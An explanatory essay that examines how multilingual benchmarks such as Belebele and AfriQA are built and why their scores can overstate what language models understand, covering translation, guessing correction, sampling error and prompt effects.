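# Why multilingual reading benchmarks overstate what language models understand

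## Multilingual benchmarks and the claims they support

Developers of language models often state how many languages a model handles. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model that runs on consumer hardware, Meta's developers put the number at about 140, "with robust multilingual knowledge and reasoning". Evidence for such claims comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Meta's team ran Muse Glimmer on several, including a reading test called Belebele and a knowledge test called MMLU-ProX. Belebele covers 122 language varieties, which are distinct forms of a language, such as dialects, national standards or forms in another script. MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages. Some of the 140 languages therefore have no items in either test.

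Belebele is a reading comprehension test in which the model answers questions about a passage it is given. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* that the passage defines this type of test. A reading question should depend on the passage, whereas a general-knowledge question draws on what the model learned in training. Some reading tests are multiple choice, while others ask the model to pick out the words in the passage that answer the question.

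Belebele also shows how a score turns into a larger claim. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%. Bandarkar and colleagues counted the language varieties in which each model got at least half the questions right. XLM-V, a fairly small model with training text spread over many languages, managed this in 85 of the 122. Llama 2, which is nearly sixty times larger and learned mostly from English, managed it in 47. The test conditions differed, since XLM-V first had extra training on English multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 saw only five worked examples. In their abstract, Bandarkar and colleagues concluded that the small multilingual models "still understand far more languages". That is an inference from the counts, and it holds only if half marks is a sensible threshold and a model cannot reach it without understanding the passage.

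Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. The idea comes from psychology, where testers try to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". In Belebele, the phenomenon is language comprehension, the task is answering multiple-choice questions, and the metric is the percentage correct. A score can fail to support a conclusion about the phenomenon because the task covers only a small part of it, or because the task also demands something unrelated, such as following a strict answer format.

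Benchmark developers often don't examine whether scores support the claims based on them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, including ones that weren't multilingual. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity. About a third compared models' scores with people's, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

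The question is most pressing for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or annotated data, however many people speak them. Quechua, for example, has millions of speakers and still counts as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found no agreed definition of the term. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers instead used missing software tools, a shortage of linguists or a small number of speakers.

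Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, offered a more exact scale. They sorted languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets each had in two research catalogues and the number of its Wikipedia pages. Class 5, the "Winners", includes English, Spanish and Japanese. Zulu and Irish are in class 2. Class 0, the "Left-Behinds", holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those they classified, with about a billion speakers in total. In their opening example, an official language with 29 million native speakers had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while another with 18 million native speakers had 5,500 articles.

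### Translating a test or writing a new one

To make a test in many languages, developers can write original passages and questions in each language or translate an English test. Translation normally produces a parallel benchmark, which has the same items in every language.

*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for translated benchmarks. Models are given two sentences and must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so it is not strictly a reading comprehension test. Crowdworkers wrote 7,500 pairs in English, and professional translators put them into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. Conneau and colleagues thought it close to impossible to annotate data in every language a commercial system might meet. For the languages they did cover, they preferred translation to fresh writing because it avoided the variation that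 might arise if speakers of different languages interpreted the same writing instructions differently. Translation also let them keep a pool of English-speaking workers they already trusted. Since every sentence existed in all 15 languages, a tester could also pair an Arabic sentence with a French one.

Earlier studies had found that people judge the sentiment of Arabic sentences differently from that of their English translations, mostly for cultural reasons. Conneau and colleagues acknowledged that a translated test cannot capture such differences. They also had bilingual annotators relabel a sample to check whether the correct answers were still correct after translation. The annotators agreed with the original English label 85% of the time on the English text and 83% on the French. That is reassuring about French, which has plenty of experienced translators, but the check did not extend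 to Swahili or Urdu.

A year later, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama extended the method to reading comprehension in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019). They suspected that models could solve the existing cross-lingual tests word by word, and wanted a task that required finding an answer inside a longer paragraph. Their test, XQuAD, consists of 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD, a well-known English reading test, translated into ten languages. Translators received the English paragraphs with special symbols around each answer, and kept those symbols around the matching words in the translation.

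XQuAD's results show why developers like parallel tests. Multilingual BERT, a widely used model at the time, scored 88.9 in English, 75.5 in Spanish and 42.7 in Thai, on a scale that runs to 100 and gives partial credit for overlapping words. The passages and questions are the same in every language, so harder subjects in the Thai test can't explain the gap, as they could if each language had its own passages and questions.

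Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019), in *MLQA*, tried to keep this advantage without translating the passages. They argued that translating documents by hand takes a huge amount of work and can produce unnatural text, so they searched Wikipedia for sentences with the same meaning in several languages and took the paragraphs around them. Crowdworkers wrote questions on the English paragraphs. Translators then put the questions into six other languages and marked the answers in the original Wikipedia paragraphs in those languages.

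The compromise was hard to extend to more languages. English and German Wikipedia shared 5.4 million matching sentences, but only 1,340 had a match in all seven languages, and those tended to be the opening lines of articles. Lewis and colleagues settled for sentences that matched across four languages. Even then, translators found no answer in the native paragraph for between 6.6% and 21.9% of questions, depending on the language. All seven languages had large Wikipedias. A language with a few thousand articles would provide almost no matching sentences, so developers who wanted a parallel test in a hundred languages had little choice but to translate the passages as well.

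Bandarkar and colleagues, who built Belebele, cited XNLI's arguments for parallel tests, chiefly that similar items in every language allow direct comparison of scores. By their count, the main parallel tests of language understanding together covered fewer than 30 languages at the time. Other developers took the opposite approach. TyDi QA uses questions collected from speakers of each language, without translation, and AfriQA pairs questions in African languages with passages in English and French.

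### An audit of 51 benchmarks

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 51 public benchmarks from the research literature, leaderboards and community collections. Many of them bundle older datasets, so the team, from Microsoft Research India and IIT Gandhinagar, split them into their parts and removed duplicates, which left 242 datasets in 219 languages. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each paper and recorded the languages, the tasks and whether the content was translated, with a supporting passage for each judgement. People then checked the records against the papers. The selection is broad but not random. About fifteen of the 51 benchmarks centre on the languages of India, and a different selection would change the survey's percentages.

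Uppadhyay and colleagues' main result is that 56% of dataset-language pairs were translations from English, 36% were original material and 8% were partly adapted. A dataset in 30 languages counts as 30 pairs.

This appears to conflict with an earlier survey, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61.4% used untranslated material. The two surveys covered different collections, but much of the disagreement probably comes from the unit of counting. Wu and colleagues counted papers, so a paper with one set of German news questions counted as much as one with a translated test in 100 languages. When Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each dataset once, their result also reversed, with 53% original and 35% translated. Developers write original tests more often than they translate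 existing ones, but a translated test typically covers many more languages. The count by pairs is therefore more relevant for judging the evidence behind a claim about a hundred languages.

Tests in the languages with the fewest resources also rely more on translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues grouped languages by the six resource classes of Joshi and colleagues, and found that only about 20% of the pairs in class 0, the lowest, were original material, compared with roughly 40% in class 5, the highest. However, Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of original material of any region, because African researchers and speakers built datasets from scratch. Tests for Europe and East Asia relied most on translation.

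The datasets covered many languages, but many of them only thinly. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appeared in 19 or more datasets, while some languages appeared in only one, so no second result exists to confirm or contradict the first. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share of languages with a single dataset at 36%, but they also give the count as 48 of 219, which is 22%. Because these figures disagree, it is safest to give the share as a range of 22% to 36%. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, of which the datasets included two.

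A simple list of languages would make the field look generous to small ones, since 65% of the 219 fall in classes 0 and 1. The number of things that anyone tests in them tells a different story. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the datasets into 15 types of task, including question answering, translation, mathematics, coding and safety:

| Resource level | Languages in the audit | Types of task per language |
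|---|---|---|
| Class 5 ("Winners") | 10 | 14 (median) |
| Classes 0 to 2 | 160 | 1 to 3 (typical) |

For class 0 languages, translation and classifying texts by sentiment or topic made up more than half of all testing. Coding, safety and instruction following made up about 1% each. A good result in one of these languages covers only one or two tasks, so it is weak evidence of a model's ability in the language as a whole.

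Uppadhyay and colleagues then read the reports, model cards and blog posts that developers published for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and eight were closed. Eight of the 23 releases (35%) gave no result on any multilingual dataset. Developers listed the languages they had tested in 73% of the open-weight releases and 12% of the closed ones. Twenty of the 23 releases contained no analysis of contamination, the presence of test items or their translations in a model's training data.

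Developers who did report multilingual results seldom chose the same tests. The three most popular, INCLUDE (knowledge), MGSM (mathematics) and FLORES-200 (translation), each appeared in only four of the 23 releases, and none of them tests reading comprehension. FLORES-200, which consists of English web passages translated into about 200 languages, also supplied the passages for Belebele. Collections built around African or Indian languages, such as AfroBench and MILU, hardly appeared. Some claims about many languages therefore have no published multilingual score behind them, and a reader who wants to compare two models will often find no test with results for both.

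A published reading score can mislead. Short passages and ready-made answers may let a model succeed with little reading. Translation may add errors or leave traces of English, and a single language code may cover several varieties. The model may also process other languages through English, or its training data may have included the test texts. A score that looks high may still be far below a native reader's.

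## Belebele: how it is built and what a score means

Bandarkar and colleagues, nearly all of them at Meta, built Belebele from existing translations in FLORES-200. This saved well over half of the translation work, measured by word count. It also meant that Belebele's passages took their subjects, their length and any mistakes in wording from FLORES-200.

### From English web pages to 122 varieties

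The passages were originally written in English for Wikinews (news reports), Wikijunior (children's non-fiction) and Wikivoyage (travel advice). The FLORES translators were native speakers of the target languages who were fluent in English and had translation experience. They were told to keep the text informative and standardized, and had guidance on names, abbreviations, idioms and pronouns.

To turn this translation dataset into a reading test, Bandarkar and colleagues hired a language services company, whose annotators wrote questions and answers in English. They chose multiple choice partly because differences in word endings make tests that ask for the exact words of an answer harder to score in some languages than in others. Models can also more easily answer yes/no questions from general knowledge. Bandarkar and colleagues left out questions that call for common sense or chains of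 reasoning, so that scores would depend as little as possible on anything other than comprehension of the language.

Belebele's guidelines required annotators to write questions that could be answered from the passage alone, but not without reading it. All the options had to be reasonably plausible. If the right answer repeated words from the passage, at least some of the wrong ones had to as well, so that a reader couldn't find the right answer by skimming. Annotators also had to phrase the questions in their own words and avoid double negatives and vague qualifiers such as "very".

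The researchers worked in five rounds. In each, they read a sample of questions and ran a program over all of them, looking for patterns that would let a model guess well. The program measured, for instance, whether right answers shared more words with the passage than wrong answers did, or differed in length. In the final round, about 20% of the questions failed, and the researchers removed them. Among the remaining questions, a statistical test found no difference between right and wrong answers on these features (p = 0.81). MCTest, an older English reading test, largely failed the same check.

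The researchers also trained a classifier on "bags of words", which record the words in a text but not their order. Its best accuracy on the 900 questions was 28%, compared with 25% for guessing and the 44% it reached on MCTest. This is good evidence that a model can't score well just by matching words, at least in English, the language tested, but weaker evidence that a model has to read the passage. A bag-of-words classifier has no general knowledge of the world, whereas a large language model may have enough to rate some options as unlikely without the passage.

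People fluent in English and the target language then translated the questions and answers, without machine translation, and a second person proofread and edited each translation. The translators could see the FLORES version of the passage and had to follow its translation choices, even when they disagreed. For example, one Hungarian passage uses "Jesus" instead of the Hungarian "Jézus", so the translators had to write "Jesus" in the question too.

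People often write Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Nepali and Sinhala in Latin letters online. FLORES had no Latin-script versions of these languages, so annotators converted the passages from the native scripts with the help of software.

The finished test has 900 questions on 488 passages in each of 122 language varieties, which makes 109,800 rows of data. Two questions accompany each of 412 passages, and the other 76 have one each. In English, the average passage has 79 words in four sentences, the average question has 13 words and the average answer option has four. The English passages total roughly 39,000 words. Seven languages appear in two scripts each, so the 122 varieties cover 115 languages, from 27 language families.

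### A question about insects

One passage in the test starts by stating that insects were the first animals to fly. Flight helped them escape enemies and find food and mates more efficiently. Most insects can also fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide from predators. Today, only dragonflies and mayflies cannot.

The first question is what the ability to fold the wings back increases. The options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The correct answer is hiding spaces, but the passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so recognising a familiar word isn't enough. A reader has to see that the passage links food and mates to flight, that the next sentence moves on to folding, and that "This" in the sentence after that refers to the folding.

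Bandarkar and colleagues point out that a reader must understand three sentences to rule out the other options with confidence. But a careless reader could get the same mark by finding "fold" in the passage and noticing "hide" in the next sentence.

The second question asks which of four things the passage does not mention as affected by flight: reproduction, life span, food gathering or efficiency. The answer is life span. To get it, a reader must connect reproduction with finding mates and set aside the reasonable inference that insects live longer if they escape their enemies.

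In the paper's illustration of this item, the second question in the Khmer version does not match its answer options. The question asks what damage Australia's former government expected from ratifying the Kyoto agreement, but the options are about insects. The error may exist only in the illustration. If it is also in the data, understanding Khmer would not help a model answer the question.

### Reading a score

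Because guessing earns about 25%, the bottom of the scale is 25 and not zero. To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and rearranging gives:

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 50% therefore becomes 0.25/0.75, or 33%. An accuracy of 76% becomes 68%.

The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all four options. But a model may rule out two options and guess between the other two. It then gets about half of these questions right, so the corrected score is still too high. Scores can also fall below 25% when a model writes its answer freely, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Llama 2's chat version scored 21.9% in Kannada.

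The 2023 claim that XLM-V understood far more languages than Llama 2 used a threshold of 50% correct answers, which is only a third after correction for guessing. Bandarkar and colleagues also gave figures for a threshold of 70%, or 60% after correction. Llama 2 passed that threshold in 32 varieties and XLM-V in about 26, so XLM-V's lead came from languages it could read only a little.

A score also depends on which 900 questions the annotators happened to write. Its standard error is usually calculated as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy this is 1.7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.3 points either side of the score. The margin is 1.4 points at 95% accuracy and 2.8 points at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. A model therefore needs about 28% before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. Ten of XLM-V's 122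 scores lie within 3.3 points of the 50% line, and a different set of questions could have moved them across it.

This formula assumes the questions are independent, which they aren't, because 824 of the 900 share a passage with another question. A model that misreads a passage, or is given a bad translation, may get both questions wrong. If ρ is the correlation between results on two questions about the same passage, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 0.92ρ, where 0.92 is the share of questions that are paired. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin at 50% accuracy widens from 3.3 points to 3.6. In the worst case, where a model always gets both questions right or both wrong, it widens to 4.5.

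Averages over many languages have a similar problem, because the 122 versions of a question all come from one English original. If the original is easy, most of the versions are probably easy too. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested small models on Belebele in four languages. To measure how much the results varied, they randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times, keeping the four language versions of each question together. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, also resampled whole questions in a study of 16 African languages, because resampling single answers would understate the uncertainty. Neither study resampled whole passages, which would also have accounted for paired questions that share a passage.

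Shared questions are an advantage, however, when comparing two languages. Suppose a model gets 80% in one language and 77% in another. With two separate sets of 900 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With the same questions in both languages, the margin depends on how many questions the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. If it gets 63 right only in the first language and 36 right only in the second, the margin is about 2.2 points and the gap is probably real. Calculating this margin requires the results for each question, which a table of percentages doesn't provide.

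Testers also prompt models differently. Bandarkar and colleagues gave some models five worked examples in English and others only English instructions. When they machine-translated the instructions into the language of the test, the average for Llama 2's chat version fell from 44.9% to 38.7%. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) uses no English in the prompt. The model sees three answered examples and must write out the option it chooses instead of giving a letter. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) tried five prompts for tasks of this kind and reported the best result, which tends to raise scores. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come entirely from how the models were tested.

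### The human baseline and the limits of the test

For the human baseline, four of the paper's authors each answered about 30 randomly chosen English questions without seeing the correct answers. They averaged 97.6%. The 95% confidence interval for all 900 questions is 93.1% to 99.5%, which is consistent with about three mistakes in roughly 120 answers.

The four were hardly typical readers, since they had helped design the test. More importantly, Bandarkar and colleagues report testing people only in English, though they state that people fluent in the target language can answer all the questions with focused reading. If a model gets 80% in Zulu, we can't tell from their paper whether a Zulu speaker would get 97% or 85% on the same text.

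The Belebele paper also warns that translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text written directly in a language, may change the nature of the task, so scores in other languages may not be directly comparable with scores in English. This warning is a safer guide to reading the scores than the paper's earlier statement that Belebele poses "an equivalent challenge in all languages".

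The annotators also found mistakes in the FLORES translations, which other researchers have since re-evaluated. These mistakes were rare, but across 122 varieties they added up to a fair number, especially in lower-resource languages. Correcting FLORES was outside the project's scope, so the researchers and the company discussed each case and worded the questions and answers to fit as well as possible.

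The third limit is that the content is centred on English. By design, the test leaves out how languages differ in formality, in their speakers' values and in what people choose to write about. Bandarkar and colleagues accepted this so that results would be comparable across languages. The test is therefore better suited to measuring whether a model reads Zulu as well as English on the same subject matter than whether it can read what Zulu speakers write.

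As a check against another test, "The Belebele Benchmark" compares Belebele scores with XNLI scores for three models in 15 languages and finds a correlation of 0.85. This is only mildly reassuring, because both tests consist of material translated from English and models have far more training text in some languages than in others, so any two such tests would probably largely agree.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

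Llama 2 had the best English score in 2023, at 90.9%. Models did far worse in most other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 83.1% in French but 32.8% in Tamil and 28.4% in Igbo. In Modern Standard Arabic, it got 69.3% in Arabic script and 31.1% in Latin letters. XLM-V had the highest average over all 122 varieties, 60.2%, after training on machine-translated questions in the target languages. Llama 2's chat version did better in most languages when software first translated the items into English.

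Large models improved quickly after that. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on Belebele in 11 African languages. GPT-3.5 averaged 36.2%, GPT-4 69.6% and GPT-4o 76.0%. Corrected for guessing, GPT-3.5 scored 15% and GPT-4o 68%. In English, GPT-4o scored 95.9% before correction.

The average of 76% hides very large differences between languages. Of the 11 languages, GPT-4o, the best model in the study, did best in Afrikaans and worst in Bambara, the language that gave Belebele its name. The gap was 56.1 points, so its Bambara score could not have been higher than 43.9%, even if its Afrikaans score had been perfect.

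Models now have almost no room to improve their English scores on Belebele. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) reports 97.7% for GPT-4o and 97.6% for GPT-5.4-mini on English versions of the questions, level with the human baseline. These scores come from only 87 and 82 questions, so each model made two mistakes. The full test would do little to rank models this good, since one percentage point is nine questions and a few questions may have faulty answers. Because English scores can't rise much above about 97%, the gap between English and other languages will shrink as models improve, even if their reading of English is improving too.

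Outside English, the test still separates models, especially the small ones that anyone can download. Hossen and colleagues averaged scores over English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Llama 3.2 got 36.9% with 1 billion parameters and 63.5% with 3 billion. Qwen3 got 48.7% with 1.7 billion and 74.5% with 4 billion. Both differences are over 25 points, far beyond sampling error.

The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 37.9% in Pashto, according to *PashtoCorp* (2026), although the prompts were not identical. The smallest Qwen3 scored 27.7%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, scored 64.6%. *PashtoCorp* presents this as the first published Pashto result for a large language model on Belebele, but Bandarkar and colleagues had already reported 32.3% for GPT-3.5.

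Scores in European languages are higher. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the technical report on an 11-billion-parameter model, gives an average of 83.0% over 28 European varieties, a large improvement on the previous version's 68.7%. The report takes this as confirmation of "robust reading comprehension abilities". After correction for guessing, however, 83% becomes 77%, so the score gives no evidence of comprehension on nearly a quarter of the questions. The average across varieties can also hide a low score in one of them.

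*AfriqueLLM* (2026) has results by language for several small models, each tested with five worked examples. AfriqueLlama 8B is a Llama model with further training on African languages. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | AfriqueLlama 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.6 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Afrikaans | 78.0 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Swahili | 53.2 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
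| Amharic | 35.6 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Tigrinya | 31.4 | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Yoruba | 30.7 | 41.4 | 32.7 |
| Wolof | 29.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

The models rank differently from one language to another. Llama 3.1 is the best of the three in English by 8 points and the worst in Swahili by 8. Someone who used the English scores to choose a model for Swahili speakers would pick the worst of the three, and Belebele is useful for showing this.

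These are small models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better in many of these languages, but it is hard to know by how much because few of the model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined included Belebele scores.

At the bottom of the table, scores are too low to distinguish the models, the opposite of the problem in English. All three models score between 27% and 30% in Wolof, so close to chance that their order means little. A model that had learned some basic Wolof could score about the same as one that had learned none.

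## AfriQA: questions in African languages, passages in English and French

Wolof is also one of the ten languages in AfriQA, a question-answering test that appears beside Belebele in several larger test suites. Native speakers wrote AfriQA's questions in their own languages, while Belebele's were translated from English. AfriQA's English and French passages come from Wikipedia.

Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues (2023) used English and French passages in *AfriQA* because the web has little text in African languages. Two of the dataset's languages, Bemba and Fon, had no Wikipedia at the time. A Bemba speaker looking for a fact online will often find it only in English. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether a system could take a question in Bemba, find the answer in English and return it in Bemba. Most of them belong to Masakhane, a non-profit community that works on language technology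 for African languages. They built the dataset with Google, which funded it.

### How speakers and translators built the dataset

For each language, a team of two to six native speakers worked in four stages.

1. **Writing questions.** Team members saw the first 250 characters of popular Wikipedia articles in their language and wrote factual or procedural questions that this text did not answer. They were free to follow their curiosity. Since they had not seen the answer, they could not borrow its wording, as people often do when they write questions about a passage in front of them. Coordinators removed personal questions and matters of opinion, such as what the best dessert is.
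2. **Translating the questions.** Where possible, a different team member translated each question into a pivot language, the widely used language in which the search for an answer takes place. This was French for Fon and Wolof, and English for the other eight.
3. **Finding an answer.** The team entered the translated question into a Google search tool that returned Wikipedia paragraphs. An annotator chose a paragraph that answered the question and marked the shortest run of words containing the answer, or recorded that no paragraph did.
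4. **Translating the answer back.** Another team member put the marked words into the African language.

The teams changed this procedure for three languages. Bemba writers saw prompts about Zambia from English Wikipedia, and Fon writers saw prompts about Benin from French Wikipedia. The Swahili team lightly edited questions from an earlier test, TyDi QA, instead of writing new ones. TyDi QA's annotators had found no Swahili paragraph that answered these questions.

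AfriQA contains 12,239 questions, of which 8,892 have an answer. The share without one ranges from 12% in Twi to 41% in Bemba. Ogundepo and colleagues attribute the gaps to missing information on Wikipedia, especially about people, places and organisations with little coverage. Speakers chose what to ask, but a question could have an answer only if English or French Wikipedia contained it. Questions about a village or a local official probably went unanswered most often, which would make the answerable questions less local than the full set.

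### A stadium in Zambia and a fire in London

One Bemba question is "Bushe Mwanawasa stadium ingisha abantu banga?", which means "What is the capacity of Mwanawasa Stadium?" The English passage describes the Levy Mwanawasa Stadium in Ndola, Zambia, and gives its capacity. The annotator marked "49,800 people" as the answer, and the translator turned this into "Abantu 49800".

A test translated from English would be unlikely to include this question, but a model could answer it with very little Bemba. The question contains the stadium's name and the English word "stadium", and 49,800 is the only number in the passage. A model that recognised the name and guessed that the answer was a number would get full marks.

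One Zulu question is "Kwenzeka ngamuphi unyaka uMlilo Omkhulu waseLondon?" (In what year did the Great Fire of London occur?). It requires more knowledge of Zulu, because "London" is the only part that an English reader would recognise. According to the passage, the fire lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. The answer is "1666" in both English and Zulu, so it doesn't need to be translated back. A model that identified the event could also answer from memory, without the passage.

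The Zulu item shows that original questions need not be about local subjects. Ogundepo and colleagues state that most of the questions concern people, places and topics closely linked to Africa, but they give no percentage. Of the four examples they print, only the stadium question has an African subject. The two besides that and the Zulu item are about the number of states in Malaysia and a sport that resembles softball. Four examples are too few to contradict the claim, but they are a reason not to treat every AfriQA question as a test of knowledge about Africa.

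### Retrieval, reading and the full pipeline

AfriQA supports three tasks. In the retrieval task, a system receives a question in an African language and searches English or French Wikipedia, split into passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The system's score is the percentage of questions for which the answer appears in the top 10, 20 or 100 passages (recall@10, recall@20 or recall@100).

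In the answering task, the system must answer in English or French. It may have to find the passages itself or may receive the passage the annotator chose. When it receives the passage, the task resembles a reading test. The full task adds a step, since the system must answer in the language of the question.

Both kinds of answer are scored by exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only if the system's answer is the same as the annotator's. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the system's words that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct words that it produced, then:

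F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a system answers the stadium question with "Its capacity is 49,800 people". Two of its five words match the marked answer, so *P* is 0.4. It includes both words of the marked answer, so *R* is 1. The answer is right, but F1 is 0.57 and exact match is zero, so a model that gives wordy answers can lose many marks.

The 2023 baselines used components that are now old, so the scores say little about current models. They are still useful for locating the difficulty, because Ogundepo and colleagues ran the same systems on questions translated by people, on questions translated by software (an open translation model called NLLB), and on the untranslated originals:

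| Task and measure | Translated by people | Translated by NLLB | Original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage (recall@10) | 67.6 | 56.6 | 19.0 |
| Reading the correct passage (F1) | 54.5 | 44.6 | 17.6 |
| Reading passages the system found (F1) | 31.1 | 24.0 | not tested |
| Full task (F1) | not tested | 16.3 | not tested |

In the row for reading the correct passage, only the language of the question changes, so the fall from 54.5 to 17.6 comes from having to understand a question in an African language. The score fell from 55.4 to 5.3 in Twi and from 66.6 to 41.7 in Igbo. Even with a human translation and the correct passage, the system lost nearly half the marks because of errors in reading English and French or strict scoring, rather than any weakness in African languages.

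Scores drop again when the system has to find its own passages, but the researchers also switched to a different reading model, so retrieval isn't the only cause. The best pipeline on the full task used Google Translate and scored 23.0, but Google Translate did not then support Bemba, Fon or Wolof. The NLLB pipeline averaged 16.3 across all ten languages and 20.3 on the seven that Google Translate supported, so most of Google's apparent lead came from leaving out three hard languages.

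### How later test suites changed the task

Later researchers used the name AfriQA for quite different tests. Ojo and colleagues included AfriQA in AfroBench as a reading task. The model receives instructions in English, a question in one of nine African languages, and an English or French passage that contains the answer. It must reply with the shortest part of the passage that answers the question. This version tests whether the model understands the question and can read English or French, but not whether it can find the passage on its own or write in an African language.

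Oddly, two open models outscored the much stronger commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 43.4 and 40.5. Aya-101, which was trained to follow instructions in about a hundred languages, scored 62.5, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 50.5. AfroXLMR, a small model fine-tuned for the task, came second to Aya-101 with 52.5.

Across five prompts, GPT-4o averaged 31.6 (95% confidence interval ±25 points), whereas Aya-101 averaged 61.9 (±1.6). GPT-4o probably understood the questions at least as well as Aya-101 did, since it led by more than ten points on Belebele in African languages in the same suite. The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the difference. Seven of the twelve models, including GPT-4o, did best with the only prompt that named the language of the question and warned that the passage was in English or French. Without that warning,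 a model might reply in the language of the question and lose the mark for a correct answer, though Ojo and colleagues did not check whether this happened. Showing the models five worked examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's score fell to 40.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 28.7.

Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), by contrast, tested models on AfriQA without passages in *MEGAVERSE*, which wrongly describes the dataset as having none. The model saw four worked examples and then a question, all in the African language, and had to answer from memory in the same language. GPT-4 averaged an F1 of 27.9, ranging from 11.6 in Wolof to 44.7 in Igbo. GPT-3.5 averaged 12.6 and Llama 2 averaged 0.9. The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 scored almost identically in every language, which suggests a problem with the format of their answers more than an equal lack of knowledge.

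Without a passage, AfriQA becomes a test of general knowledge and of writing short answers in an African language. A model may fail the stadium question because it doesn't understand Bemba, has never learned the stadium's capacity, or gives the capacity in a different form from the translator's. The score doesn't show which of these is the cause. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test about Nigeria, partly addresses this by including questions in different languages and adding sets about the United Kingdom and the United States, whose facts the models demonstrably know. When a model knows the fact, a lower score in another language points more clearly to a problem with the language.

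GPT-4's score of 27.9 and GPT-4o's 43.4 are not comparable and don't show progress from one model to the next, because GPT-4o received a passage containing the facts, while GPT-4 answered without one.

Researchers do not always make clear which version of AfriQA they used. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B on mainly African-language text, and its AfriQA score rose from 20.1 to 34.2. They do not state in the main text whether they gave the model a passage. They probably did, because its score before this training was close to the 21.8 it got in AfroBench.

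Buzaaba and colleagues also replaced 40% of this training text with English web pages about mathematics. The resulting model scored higher, at 37.7, despite having less African-language training. When they used English educational pages instead, the score was 30.3. Because the two kinds of English text had opposite effects, the results do not prove that English text raises AfriQA scores, but they do show that a score can rise without more exposure to African languages.

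The most recent paper to use AfriQA, *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026), returns to retrieval. It takes the 1,221 Twi questions that have a marked passage and tests whether a system can find that passage among 5,357 English ones, drawn from the data for all eight AfriQA languages that use English as the pivot. The collection is tiny compared with Wikipedia, but its passages resemble one another in subject and style, which makes the right one harder to find.

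*MargEmbed-Akan* also uses stricter scoring. AfriQA's own rule counts any passage that contains the answer as a success, which could include many irrelevant passages when the answer is something like "1666" or "13". The main measure in *MargEmbed-Akan* accepts only the passage the annotator marked. The AfriQA paper is inconsistent on this point, since its main text gives the lenient rule and a footnote assumes a single correct passage. Recall figures from different papers may therefore differ because of the scoring rule alone.

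There are few AfriQA results for the newest models. Ojo and colleagues made AfroBench-Lite, a cheaper selection of seven tasks for testing new releases, and left AfriQA out. They used AfroBench-Lite to test GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their results include no AfriQA score for either model. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares nine models on the same seven tasks.

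### Ten words of Bemba

AfriQA questions are usually no longer than ten words. In AfroBench's version, the question is the only text in an African language that the model has to understand. A high score is good evidence that a model can interpret a short factual question in, say, Bemba and find the answer in an English passage. In the full task, a high score is also evidence that the model can put a brief answer, often a name or number, into Bemba.

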